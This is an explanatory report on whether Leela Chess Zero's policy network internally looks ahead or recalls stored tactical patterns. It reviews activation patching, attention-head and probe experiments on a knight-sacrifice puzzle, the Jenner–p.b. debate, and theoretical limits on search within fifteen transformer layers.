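# Whether look-ahead in chess and Go networks is search or recalled tactical patterns

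## The networks and the question

The strongest chess and Go programs pair a neural network with a search program. The network rates the possible moves in a position. The search program plays out the promising ones several turns deep and runs the network again on each position it reaches. Without the search program, the network can still play by choosing each move from a single calculation on the current board, and it plays far better than most amateurs. Researchers disagree on whether the network works out a line of play within that calculation, roughly as the search program does, or draws on a very large stock of tactical patterns learned in training. Most of the evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program usually called Leela.

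Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used as their running example a position in which White can sacrifice a knight to force mate. The knight moves from f4 to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn, which opens the h-file in front of the king. The rook on d4 then moves along the rank the knight has left and mates on h4. Without this rook move, the sacrifice would be a blunder. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the same position through Leela's network with no search program attached. The network gave the knight move a probability of 70.7%. The next most likely move, a quiet push of the a-pawn, got 5.8%.

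The network may have represented the capture and the rook's arrival on h4, and preferred the knight move because of where they lead. Or the arrangement itself (a king in the corner behind its h-pawn, a knight that can check on g6, a rook with a way to the h-file) may resemble enough training positions that the network ranks the sacrifice first without working out any line. The correct move is compatible with either explanation. Jenner and colleagues went on to find representations of future moves inside the network, and *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* builds on their work, but a representation of a future move could belong to a general procedure or to a stored pattern. Whether the network searches or recalls patterns bears on mesa-optimization, the idea that training can produce a network that itself runs an optimization process.

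### One pass, and what a search adds

A forward pass is one run of the network from input position to output. It produces a policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

In normal use Leela wraps these outputs in Monte Carlo tree search, an external search that builds a tree of future positions. Each round starts from the current position and, at every position on the way down, follows the move with the highest score

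$$Q + \frac{c\,P\,\sqrt{T}}{1+N}.$$

Here $P$ is the policy output's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $T$ is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position, $Q$ is the average value of the positions evaluated below the move, and $c$ sets how much weight less explored moves get. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once and the program passes the value back up the path, changing its sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. After many rounds, the program plays the most visited move.

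Leela's developers train the network on games that the program plays against itself, using this search to pick the moves. For each position, the policy output learns to reproduce the share of search visits that each candidate move received, and the value output learns to predict the game's result. The network in most of the studies learned from records of searches that an earlier network had guided.

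The training target records the result of a search but not the lines the search examined. A network could learn to match those results by doing something like a search of its own, or by using any shortcut that gives the same answers often enough, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two. The target is also not quite right for a network that plays without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that visit shares are a noisy stand-in for the move that wins most often in searchless play, and that games played with search lead to different positions from those a network reaches without it.

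Leela looks ahead when its search program is running, as anyone can see from the code. The search also accounts for much of the program's strength. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated one Leela network at 2292 when it played straight from its policy output and at 2858 with 400 rounds of search per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a wider gap for a different network, which it rated on its own scale at 1658 for the policy alone and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. Because search adds so much strength, evidence about the full program is of little use for understanding the network alone, which is the subject of the dispute.

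### Inside T82

Most of the studies examine a Leela network labeled T82-768x15x24h, or T82. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Ruoss and colleagues list it as convolutional, an older design, but the Leela project had not yet published the details when they wrote. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million.

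A language model cuts text into tokens and keeps a separate list of numbers for each one. Similarly, T82 keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. The input for each square includes the piece standing on it, a few facts such as castling rights, and a fixed code for the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the network does not have to discover how the pieces move. The input also shows the board from the side of the player whose turn it is, so the network does not have to learn everything separately for White and Black.

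The lists then go through 15 layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them, so each square's list accumulates results that later layers can use and change. Researchers call these accumulating lists the residual stream.

Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every square, a head computes 64 weights, one for each square on the board, and brings in information mostly from the squares with large weights. A head might, for example, bring information to a rook's square about what is on its file. Any square can draw on any other, whereas a word in a typical language model can draw only on the words before it. A component named smolgen also adjusts the weights based on the whole board. Then a small feed-forward network processes each square's list separately. Across all layers, 360 heads compute 4,096 weights each, or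 about 1.5 million for a single position.

T82 scores each move from just two squares, the source square that the piece leaves and the target square where it lands. It converts the source square's final list into one vector and the target square's into another, multiplies the two vectors to get a score, discards illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities. For the knight sacrifice, the two squares are f4 and g6. Information about anything that favours the sacrifice, including a mate on h4, has to reach f4 or g6 before the last layer to raise that score. This makes the network convenient to study, because it gave Jenner and colleagues an idea of which squares to examine. Since a present move depends on its own squares at the end of the network, they guessed that a future move might also be represented on its own squares in earlier layers.

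T82 puts every position through the same 15 layers, whether the best move is a routine recapture or the start of a long forced mate, while a search program can spend longer on hard positions. If the network does calculate lines of play, it has to do so within those layers, along with everything else that goes into choosing a move.

Not all of the studies use exactly the same network. T82 normally receives the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned their copy to work without this history, because they needed to alter positions freely and could not easily make up a matching history for each one. Sandmann and colleagues mostly used the original. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a larger and stronger related network. It also has 15 layers, but it represents each square with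 a longer list of numbers and has 32 heads per layer.

### How strong a single pass is

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the design that BT4 belongs to. Its strongest network chooses moves in two ways. The policy method takes the move with the highest policy probability, which needs a single forward pass. The value method tries every legal move, evaluates each resulting position with the value output and picks the best, which needs one pass per legal move. Both are often called "searchless", but the value method is an external search one move deep, because a program outside the network generates the future positions. Ruoss and colleagues' best-known network also runs once per legal move, so its results do not show what one pass can do.

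| Player | Passes per move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T82, policy output | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| T82, value output | 1 per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| T82 with tree search | 400 search rounds | 2858 | 99.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Ruoss network, 270 million parameters | 1 per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% | Ruoss and colleagues |
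| Chessformer, policy output | 1 | 2374 | 93.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Chessformer, value output | 1 per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |

The puzzles come from the chess site Lichess, and a player must get every move of the solution right to solve one. Trying all legal moves adds around 100 Elo in these tournaments. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) put the gain at about 150 Elo for puzzles alone.

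Single-pass play has improved only a little since. Miłosz and colleagues trained the released Chessformer network further by self-play without any search, rewarding it for winning rather than for agreeing with a search. Their best version on the rating ladder gained about 17 ± 8 Elo. Another version, trained only on puzzles, raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lost about 258 Elo in playing strength. Skill at puzzles is evidently not the same as skill at chess, which is a reason for caution about the evidence on look-ahead, since most of it comes from puzzles.

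Sandmann and colleagues measured T82's rating at 2268 in their own tournament. On 28 October 2026, their Lichess bot, which played only other bots, was rated 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. Older figures look much more impressive. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot running a slightly smaller Leela network that had passed 2600 on Lichess, and Ruoss and colleagues report 2895 for their largest network in blitz against humans, the source of much talk of "grandmaster-level" play. The same network was rated 2299 in their engine tournament. The ratings in the table are all based on that network's results against Lichess bots, so they can be roughly compared with each other but not with the ratings of human masters. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" to "grandmaster", noting that none of these networks has been evaluated at classical time controls, and their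 caution seems right. Still, it is hard to attribute play this strong, from a single pass, to a few simple rules.

### Counting moves

In this report, a move is one turn by one player, which chess programmers call a ply. The knight's jump to g6 is the 1st move of the puzzle, the pawn's capture is the 2nd, and the rook's mate on h4 is the 3rd. The "3rd move" is therefore always the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The full sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The 1st and 2nd moves here share a target square, g6, because the pawn takes the knight where it lands, which is common in sacrifices.

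The one exception is "mate in $n$", which keeps its usual chess meaning and counts only the winner's turns. The winner makes $n$ moves and the loser makes $n-1$ in between, for a total of $2n-1$. A mate in two is three moves long, as in the puzzle, and a mate in four is seven.

Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on forced mates of each length, again in single-pass play. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A mate in five is nine moves long, counting the opponent's, but the network may solve it without covering all nine in one pass. It gets a fresh pass at each of its five turns, with the opponent's replies already on the board, and each choice only has to preserve the forced mate. The decline with length also does little to distinguish search from recalled patterns, since longer mates are harder to work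 out and presumably also harder to cover with stored patterns.

### Looking inside

Researchers can't tell from a network's moves alone whether it is searching or recalling tactical patterns, so they examine and alter its activations, the numbers it computes in turning a position into a move.

Activation patching begins with two positions that differ in one detail. For the knight puzzle, Jenner and colleagues alter the position so that h6, a square between the rook's destination and the black king, is occupied. The rook on h4 then gives no check, and the sacrifice just loses a knight. They run the network on both positions and save the activations. Then they run it on the original position again, but replace the activations at one place, such as the square h4 after the tenth layer, with those from the altered position. If the probability of the sacrifice drops sharply, the choice depended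 on information held at that place. If the probability barely changes, the information was either not there or also available elsewhere.

The choice of alteration matters. Putting an enemy pawn where it attacks g6 would also spoil the sacrifice, but a very shallow rule could detect the reason. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a small, weak Leela network as a filter. They kept only alterations that pushed the strong network's probability for the right move below 10% while hardly changing the weak network's rating of that move.

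Ablation is a blunter method in which the researcher sets an activation to zero, rather than replacing it with a value from another position, and looks at what changes. For instance, zeroing a single attention weight stops one head from passing information from one particular square to another. Zeroing can also do damage simply because it creates a state that did not occur in training, so a result is stronger evidence when the same treatment elsewhere in the network does little harm.

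A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact, such as the target square of the 3rd move, from the network's activations. It doesn't change the network. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to read, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. The probe might also compute part of the answer itself, so researchers train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results.

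The effect of patching or ablation is usually measured by the log-odds reduction of the correct move. A move with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A move at 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Reducing its log-odds by 1.88 lowers the odds to $e^{-1.88} \approx 0.153$ and the probability to $0.153/1.153$, or about 13%. A reduction of 1.5 would lower the probability from 50% to about 18%.

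The effect on a move's probability depends on its initial value. A log-odds reduction of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6, which lowers a 90% probability to 58% but a 99% probability only to 94%. The knight sacrifice would fall from 70.7% to about 27%, and it would still be the network's first choice if the other moves kept their proportions. A large log-odds reduction therefore shows that the network relied on something, but not necessarily that it would have played a different move.

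## Stating the two readings so that they predict different things

Patching and ablation can show that a network relied on information about a future move. To tell whether this is evidence of search, we need to know what a searching network would do differently from one that recalls patterns, and the two sides of the dispute have not always meant the same thing by "search" and "recall".

### From look-up table to tree search

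A network could find the knight sacrifice in at least six ways, ranging roughly from relying only on stored information to relying almost entirely on computation.

| Mechanism | How it would choose the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Look-up table | It has stored this exact position together with the answer. |
| Single-position heuristics | It favours the move for features of the present board, such as a check near a cornered king. |
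| Multi-move patterns | It has stored the whole combination: the king on h8, the knight's check, the rook's route to the h-file and a set of exceptions. |
| Look-ahead along one line | It represents the capture on g6 and the rook's arrival on h4, and favours the sacrifice because of where they lead. |
| Comparison of several lines | It does this for the sacrifice and for a few rival moves, and picks the move whose line ends best. |
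| Full tree search | It follows every legal move and every reply to a fixed depth. |

The two extremes, a stored answer for every position and a full tree search, are easy to rule out. T82's roughly 100 million parameters could not store answers for every chess position. A full tree search, even one move deep, would never miss a mate in one, but Lin and colleagues found a position in which BT4 gave the mating queen move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. Either BT4 does not check every legal move for mate, or a later part of the network outweighed the result of that check.

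Single-position heuristics certainly contribute to Leela's play, but Jenner and colleagues tried to exclude them from their experiments by discarding puzzles that a weak network could solve. The remaining explanations are multi-move patterns, look-ahead along one line, and comparison of several lines. Leela does store tactical patterns of some kind. In BT4's fourth layer, Lin and colleagues found a feature that responds to skewers, in which a check forces the king to move and exposes the rook or queen behind it to capture. The dispute is about whether the network has anything beyond such patterns.

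### Where Jenner and p.b. disagree

In 2024 Erik Jenner, who led the look-ahead study, debated this with p.b., an author on the web forum LessWrong. It began in the comments on the post where Jenner and colleagues presented their results.

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. A network looks ahead if it represents specific moves that it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its current move. To search, it must also compare different lines of play. A network might follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a safe-looking move without working out where it leads. This would be look-ahead but arguably not search. Jenner and colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead, although Jenner strongly suspected that it sometimes compares lines too.

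The claim also does not specify the network's algorithm. Jenner told Filan (2024) in a podcast interview that the network might start from an attractive mate and work back to the move that prepares it, or it might take each candidate move in turn and consider good follow-ups. The experiments do not distinguish between these two methods.

For p.b., the important distinction is between multi-move patterns and any procedure that works out lines of play. On this view, look-ahead and search are a general algorithm that combines two simpler abilities, predicting plausible moves and evaluating positions, to assess the positions those moves lead to. A multi-move pattern comes from specialisation. The network first learns that the knight sacrifice is often good in positions resembling the puzzle. Further training then adds the exceptions. The sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if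 a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, because the knight's departure from f4 opens the bishop's diagonal.

Such a pattern has to include information about h4, because the sacrifice fails if the rook cannot mate there. Disturbing that information would spoil the network's choice, as it did in the patching experiments. p.b. concluded that these methods could not separate patterns from look-ahead even in principle. This is a good reason not to read much into Jenner's definition, since a stored pattern that includes the rook's arrival on h4 arguably represents a future move and uses it. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* also lists as a limitation that its experiments cannot settle whether Leela's behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. But p.b.'s "in principle" is too strong, because the same methods can show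 whether one component serves many different motifs, and Jenner pointed to attention heads that seemed to do so.

According to p.b., the two readings differ in practice on new combinations of familiar facts. Suppose no piece in the training data ever blocked the rook's mate on h4. A network could still have learned how bishops move and that a piece can block a check. If it relied on patterns, it would have no reason to connect these facts with the sacrifice, and would play it even with a black bishop on d2. A network that looked ahead would reach the position after the rook's move, find the block and reject the sacrifice. An algorithm can handle inputs unlike any in training, so it needs fewer examples and less stored knowledge than a set of patterns, which can only cover an exception if it appears in the training data.

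Jenner saw a continuum here. A network could learn the sacrifice for exactly these squares, or apply the same mechanism to the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn something more general, that a pawn on h7 is effectively pinned when its capture would expose the king to mate. It would then find captures on g6 by other pieces too. What the network learns from one example of the bishop's block could broaden in the same way:

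1. It applies only to a rook mate on h4, and the network gets the same block wrong when the rook mates on h3.
2. It applies to rook mates anywhere on the h-file.
3. It applies to rook mates on any file or rank.
4. It applies to mates by a bishop as well.
5. It applies when a rook traps the queen instead of the king.

At the far end, Jenner imagined a player whose success depends only on a simple measure of difficulty, such as the length of the line and the number of options along it. He did not expect Leela or any human to play like that, and guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

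p.b. replied that the argument did not need a sharp boundary. It was enough that some part of the range is plainly pattern recognition and would still produce the observed results. p.b. also expected a turning point along the way. Patterns improve by storing more, while an algorithm makes much of the stored knowledge unnecessary, so a network that was turning into a searcher should at some stage shed what it no longer needs. Small networks do this on toy tasks when they suddenly begin to generalise, which researchers call grokking. Jenner saw no such turning point on his scale, but said he would probably put Leela on the pattern side of it. He expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns, and found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of its strength.

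So they disagreed less about Leela than about how to describe it. The amount of stored knowledge seems a poor test, since the full Leela program certainly searches and uses all the knowledge in its network to do so. A better test is what the network's accuracy depends on. If the network recalls patterns, its accuracy should depend mainly on how often similar combinations occurred in training. If it works lines out, its accuracy should depend mainly on how long the line is and how many moves it has to consider. Both p.b.'s unseen combinations and Jenner's imaginary player suggest this test.

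### Withholding a motif

p.b. proposed a thought experiment that applies it. Train a network on two tasks, predicting the best move and predicting whether the position contains a forced mate. Choose one motif, a recurring tactical pattern such as the knight sacrifice, and remove it from the mate examples but not from the move examples. The network should still learn to play the combination. Then test whether it also predicts the mate.

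A network that looks ahead can follow the moves it predicts to the final position and recognise the mate there. A network that relies on patterns has seen no training example connecting this pattern with a forced mate, so it should miss the mate. p.b. expected a success rate at or near zero, and thought such a result would show that the network had not really learned to look ahead.

Jenner expected the network to predict the mate correctly if the motif was very narrow, but he was much less sure if it was broad, such as every mate along the back rank. He also thought success more likely if the two tasks shared most of their computation. Jenner and colleagues describe T82 as having this design, with policy and value outputs that both read from one transformer. The shared part may already compute that the sacrifice works when choosing the move, and the mate output could use this without following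 the line, so success would prove little. Failure would be more informative, though the mate output might just not have learned to use what the shared part contains.

A stricter version would remove a combination from both tasks but keep its parts. For p.b.'s bishop example, this would mean deleting every training position in which a bishop on d2 spoils the sacrifice, keeping other sacrifices and other bishop blocks, and testing whether the network avoids the knight move when the bishop is there. Both versions require training a new network, because you can't remove examples from one that has already learned from them.

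Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a similar test on a different network. They trained it on moves chosen by the chess program Stockfish, after removing about 2.5 million of 528 million positions. The removed positions had more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network then fully solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. The small drop is evidence against anything like a look-up table, but weaker evidence against recalled patterns, because the network may still recognise a familiar mate when there is an extra queen elsewhere on the board.

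### What fifteen layers allow

To see how much search might fit into T82's 15 layers, take the figure of about 30 legal moves per position that Mészáros and colleagues give. A full-width search, which follows every move at every turn, then has to cover

$$30^3 = 27{,}000 \quad\text{lines at three moves, and}\quad 30^7 \approx 22\text{ billion at seven.}$$

Between layers, T82 holds 768 numbers for each of 64 squares, or 49,152 numbers. This is fewer than two numbers for each three-move line, and at seven moves there would be about 445,000 lines for every number. A conventional program needs little memory because it goes through the lines one after another, but this takes a great many steps in sequence. The standard pruning method, alpha-beta, skips lines that cannot affect the choice, but even in the best case it leaves about 837,000 lines at seven moves. It also has to finish some lines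 before it can skip others.

A forced line requires far fewer positions. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time and the network already favours the right moves, looking seven moves ahead requires only seven future positions. T82 also has room to consider some alternatives. A search that tried three moves at each of the player's own turns and one reply at each of the opponent's would cover 81 lines and 159 positions over seven moves. T82 would have about 300 numbers for each position, and might need fewer, since most of the board stays the same along a line. Every layer also works on all the squares at once, so extra lines need not take extra layers. Another commenter on Jenner's post argued that a network able to follow one line should be able to follow several in parallel.

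The number of layers does not directly limit the number of moves either. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that find paths through a graph, a set of points with one-way links between them. They proved that a transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, can look

$$1 + 2^{\,k-3}$$

links ahead. In their construction, each point keeps a record of which points it can reach within a certain distance, and each further layer combines these records and doubles the distance. Six layers are enough for nine links, and 15 layers for 4,097. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search (2024)* reports that transformers trained on graph problems learned a similar method, merging the sets of points that can be reached from each point.

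Chess is harder than these graph problems, where the input lists every link. A chess network receives one position and would have to construct the later ones itself. The opponent also chooses every second move, so finding one path to mate is not enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way (2025)* proves that $d$ layers can decide whether two points are connected in any graph of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ points. For 40 layers this is 1,024 points, but for 15 it is less than one, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a network of T82's depth. A 15-layer network could still succeed, because the theorem gives only a sufficient depth.

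Even if a network has enough layers for the procedure, training may not find it. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models graphs with several branches of equal length and asked for the first point on the branch leading to a target, with no intermediate steps written down. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve problems of up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing, so evidently the models had more trouble finding the method than carrying it out.

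Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems of a single length, and they note that earlier work using a mixture of short and long problems reached at least 15 steps even with small networks. Chess games also contain both short and long combinations, so training on them may be closer to training on the mixture. The low limits on steps in Xu and colleagues' models are therefore weak evidence about Leela.

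The most general kind of procedure would be depth-extendable, meaning that it could handle longer lines by repeating the same step, without new stored patterns. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in networks that run one block of layers repeatedly. After training on small mazes with 20 repetitions, the networks solved about half of a set of larger mazes. With five more repetitions and no further training, they solved over 70%. Running the networks for longer also improved their results on chess puzzles harder than those in training. T82 cannot run for longer in this way, because each of its layers has its own weights and runs once. If it uses the same step at several depths, training had to build that step into each layer that performs it, or fit several moves into one layer.

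A 15-layer network can therefore run at most a bounded and selective search. This rules out a full tree search of any useful depth, but it doesn't favour patterns over the other possibilities. Leela's external search is also bounded and selective when it stops after 400 rounds, and so is a human player's calculation of two or three candidate moves. Long lines are a problem for patterns too because, as p.b. pointed out, practically every deep combination is new. The two readings predict that T82 will fail first on different long lines.

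### Five predictions

The most direct prediction is about shared mechanisms. If the network has a general procedure, the same components should handle different motifs and different numbers of moves ahead, and damaging those components should affect all of these. If it has a store of patterns, damaging one component should mostly affect particular motifs. The contrast is weaker for basic components, such as an attention head that follows rook moves, because many patterns could share them, as Jenner and p.b. both accept.

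The two readings make different predictions about reach, which is how far ahead the network can follow a line. A bounded search should reach roughly as far in rare motifs as in common ones if the lines have similar numbers of plausible moves. A store of patterns might cover a long standard combination but miss a shorter unusual one.

Whether a network compares lines is relevant to whether it searches in Jenner's sense, because a network that looks ahead along only one line would have nothing to compare. Move probabilities add up to one, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. This can look like comparison even if a separate pattern supports each move. Better evidence would be a part of the network that receives the outcomes of two lines and responds to whichever is better.

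p.b. cared most about testing the networks on unfamiliar positions. A general search procedure should still work when the pieces move as usual but the combination is new. However, the search relies on learned move prediction and cannot find a move it never considers, so a failure in a very strange position may come from poor move prediction rather than a lack of search.

The last prediction concerns the network's policy and value outputs. If the network chooses a sacrifice because it has followed the line to mate, its value output should also show a high chance of winning. If it has recalled a pattern instead, the policy output may favour the sacrifice while the value output still reflects the material on the board. p.b. later used this contrast to test Leela on composed chess problems. The test is not conclusive, because the outputs could agree by drawing on the same stored pattern, and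 they can disagree even when the network has worked out the line. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles in which T82 finds the right move in an intermediate layer but plays another. In 97.0% of them, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move played. They got those ratings by running the network again on the later positions, so the figure does not show what the value output contained when the network chose its move.

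These are predictions for the pure cases, and a real network may well combine the two.

| Point | If the network works lines out | If the network recalls tactical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | The same components serve many motifs and serve the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves alike. | Components specialise by motif and share only basic parts, such as how pieces move. |
| Reach | Accuracy falls with the length of the line and the number of plausible moves, at a similar rate for common and rare motifs. | Accuracy depends on how common the combination was in training, and a long familiar line can be easier than a short rare one. |
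| Comparison of lines | If it searches, the outcomes of several lines meet inside the network and the better one decides. If it follows only one line, they do not. | Each pattern supports its own move, and the moves compete only through their final scores. |
| Unfamiliar positions | New combinations of familiar elements cause little loss, as long as the right moves still look plausible. | Accuracy drops sharply when a combination or its exception was missing from training. |
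| Agreement of policy and value | When the network finds a winning line, its value output rises in the same forward pass. | The policy output can favour the winning move while the value output stays moderate or low. |

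## Testing whether future moves are represented and used

All of these predictions assume that the network holds some information about later moves. Jenner and colleagues tested this in T82. They reasoned that if T82 looks ahead, it must represent future moves and use those representations to choose its current move. They replaced the information held on single squares, cut the links that carry it between squares, and trained a probe to read it. Their running example was the knight sacrifice: knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4 mate.

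### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

A network has little need to look ahead when the right move is obvious. Jenner and colleagues therefore began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a solution at least three moves long, and kept only those that met three conditions:

- T82 gives at least 50% to each of the player's moves in the solution, with the earlier moves already on the board.
- A much smaller Leela network, Little Demon 2, gives none of those moves more than 10%.
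- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5%. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and obtained 23,601.

The condition on T82 lets the researchers know which line to look for. When T82 fails a puzzle, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, though Sandmann and colleagues have since repeated the experiments on such puzzles. The condition on the reply makes the 3rd move predictable, because if the opponent had two good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose.

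Little Demon 2 has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than T82. T82 can solve the remaining puzzles and the smaller network can't, so the filter should remove puzzles that the simplest heuristics can solve. Jenner recalled that early experiments on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles, and that filtering immediately made the results cleaner. The team chose the exact thresholds by looking at puzzles, not experimental results, but they decided to filter because the early results were noisy. The reported effects therefore come from positions where the team had reason to expect large effects.

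The filter is also less demanding than it may seem. Under these conditions, Little Demon 2 gives at most 10% probability to the rook's mate on h4 even after the pawn has captured on g6, so it misses a mate in one. A puzzle that such a weak network fails to solve may require working out a line, or it may require only a pattern that a network 280 times larger has room to store.

### Altering the position

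Patching in activations from a random other puzzle made many parts of the network seem important, because almost everything differed between the two boards. The researchers instead needed a small change to the board that makes the correct move fail for a reason that is hard to see.

They generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. A candidate had to push T82's probability for the correct move below 10% without lowering Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move by more than 0.2 (for example, from a probability of 10% to about 8%). They also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often just let the player capture the opponent's queen. From the rest, they picked the change that altered Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

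This procedure selected the block on h6 for the knight puzzle. The block counts as subtle because it barely changes Little Demon 2's output, but Little Demon 2 already gave the sacrifice a low probability, so any change that refutes the sacrifice would probably have little effect.

### Replacing the information on one square

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. With 64 squares and 15 layers, this takes 960 runs per puzzle. In the knight puzzle, the square that mattered most was h6 in an early layer, h4 (where the rook will give mate) in the middle layers, and g6 (where the knight lands) in the late layers.

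The design of the experiment and the network explains two of these squares. The two inputs differ only on h6, so any effect has to start there. T82 computes the knight move's score from f4 and g6, so the effect has to end on one of those squares. Nothing in the design singles out h4. The knight on f4 blocks the rook from reaching h4 at the time of the decision, so that square becomes relevant only after the knight has moved.

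The same sequence appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the 1st move's target, reduced the log-odds by 0.55 ± 0.01 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because the most important of these roughly 61 squares can differ in every puzzle, while the 3rd move's target is specified in advance. Jenner told Filan that this made it unlikely that the target squares just happened to be important for heuristic reasons.

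Patching detects only information that differs between the two positions. In the knight puzzle, h4 is empty in both, so the activations there must have carried information about h6, two squares up the file. By the middle layers, T82 had linked h4, where the rook will land, with the obstacle between that square and the king.

For the same reason, a small effect from patching a square is only weak evidence that the square does not matter. Patching source squares had much less effect than patching target squares, and Jenner and colleagues were not sure why. The rook stands on d4 in both positions, so patching d4 would not remove that information, and T82 might still depend heavily on it.

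The effects behind these averages also varied widely between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed essentially no effect even after the filtering. He had looked at a number of them by hand and thought he could explain most, but accepted that readers might not find this convincing. Where there was an effect, it was often large. A small intervention could reduce the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to around 10%, and sometimes much lower.

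### One attention weight

If the choice depends on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late ones, information must move from h4 to g6. In T82 only attention heads move information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

Jenner and colleagues then looked at which squares this head connects. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that lets the 1st move's target square draw on the 3rd move's. In the knight puzzle, this weight lets g6 draw on h4. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

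In just over one puzzle in ten, setting that single weight to zero cut the correct move's log-odds by at least 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

The intervention is larger than Jenner and colleagues suggest by stressing that they changed one number out of about 1.5 million. A square's attention weights over the 64 squares add up to one. If g6 draws almost entirely on h4, zeroing that weight removes almost everything the head adds to g6, which is one of the two squares that determine the knight move's score. The comparison with the other 4,095 weights is better evidence, because it shows that the head's influence comes through this one link.

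But in nearly nine out of ten puzzles, the effect was no larger than 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information, and Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as only one of the mechanisms behind the shift from one square to the other. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later tested L12H12 on longer sequences of moves.

The timing fits the knight puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move that T82 would choose if it stopped after each layer. At first the top move changed with every layer. From layer 4 to layer 8 it was a rook move to c4 that attacks the black queen. This move reached 69.4% in layer 4. The knight sacrifice took a narrow lead in layer 9 with 14.7%. It then rose from 16.2% in layer 10 to 35.3% in layer 11 and 53.1% in layer 12, the layers in which the important information moves from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's. It fell to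 33.2% in layer 13 and ended at 70.7%. This is only one puzzle, and a network checking the last conditions of a stored pattern could produce the same rise.

### The piece-movement heads

Planning to put a rook on h4 is only worthwhile because of what the rook does there. To find the part of T82 that computes such consequences, Jenner and colleagues looked at heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves. In a rook head, for example, each square attends mainly to the squares a rook could reach from it. From attention patterns, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They left out kings, for which they had few examples, and pawns, which move and capture differently. Queens seemed to have few heads of their own, and T82 probably handles them by combining rook and bishop heads.

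The experiment blocks the information these heads carry from the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the knight puzzle, it would stop every rook head from passing information from h4 to other squares, such as the black king's, except d4, where the rook now stands. T82 could still represent the rook's move to h4 but would lose much of the information about what follows from it.

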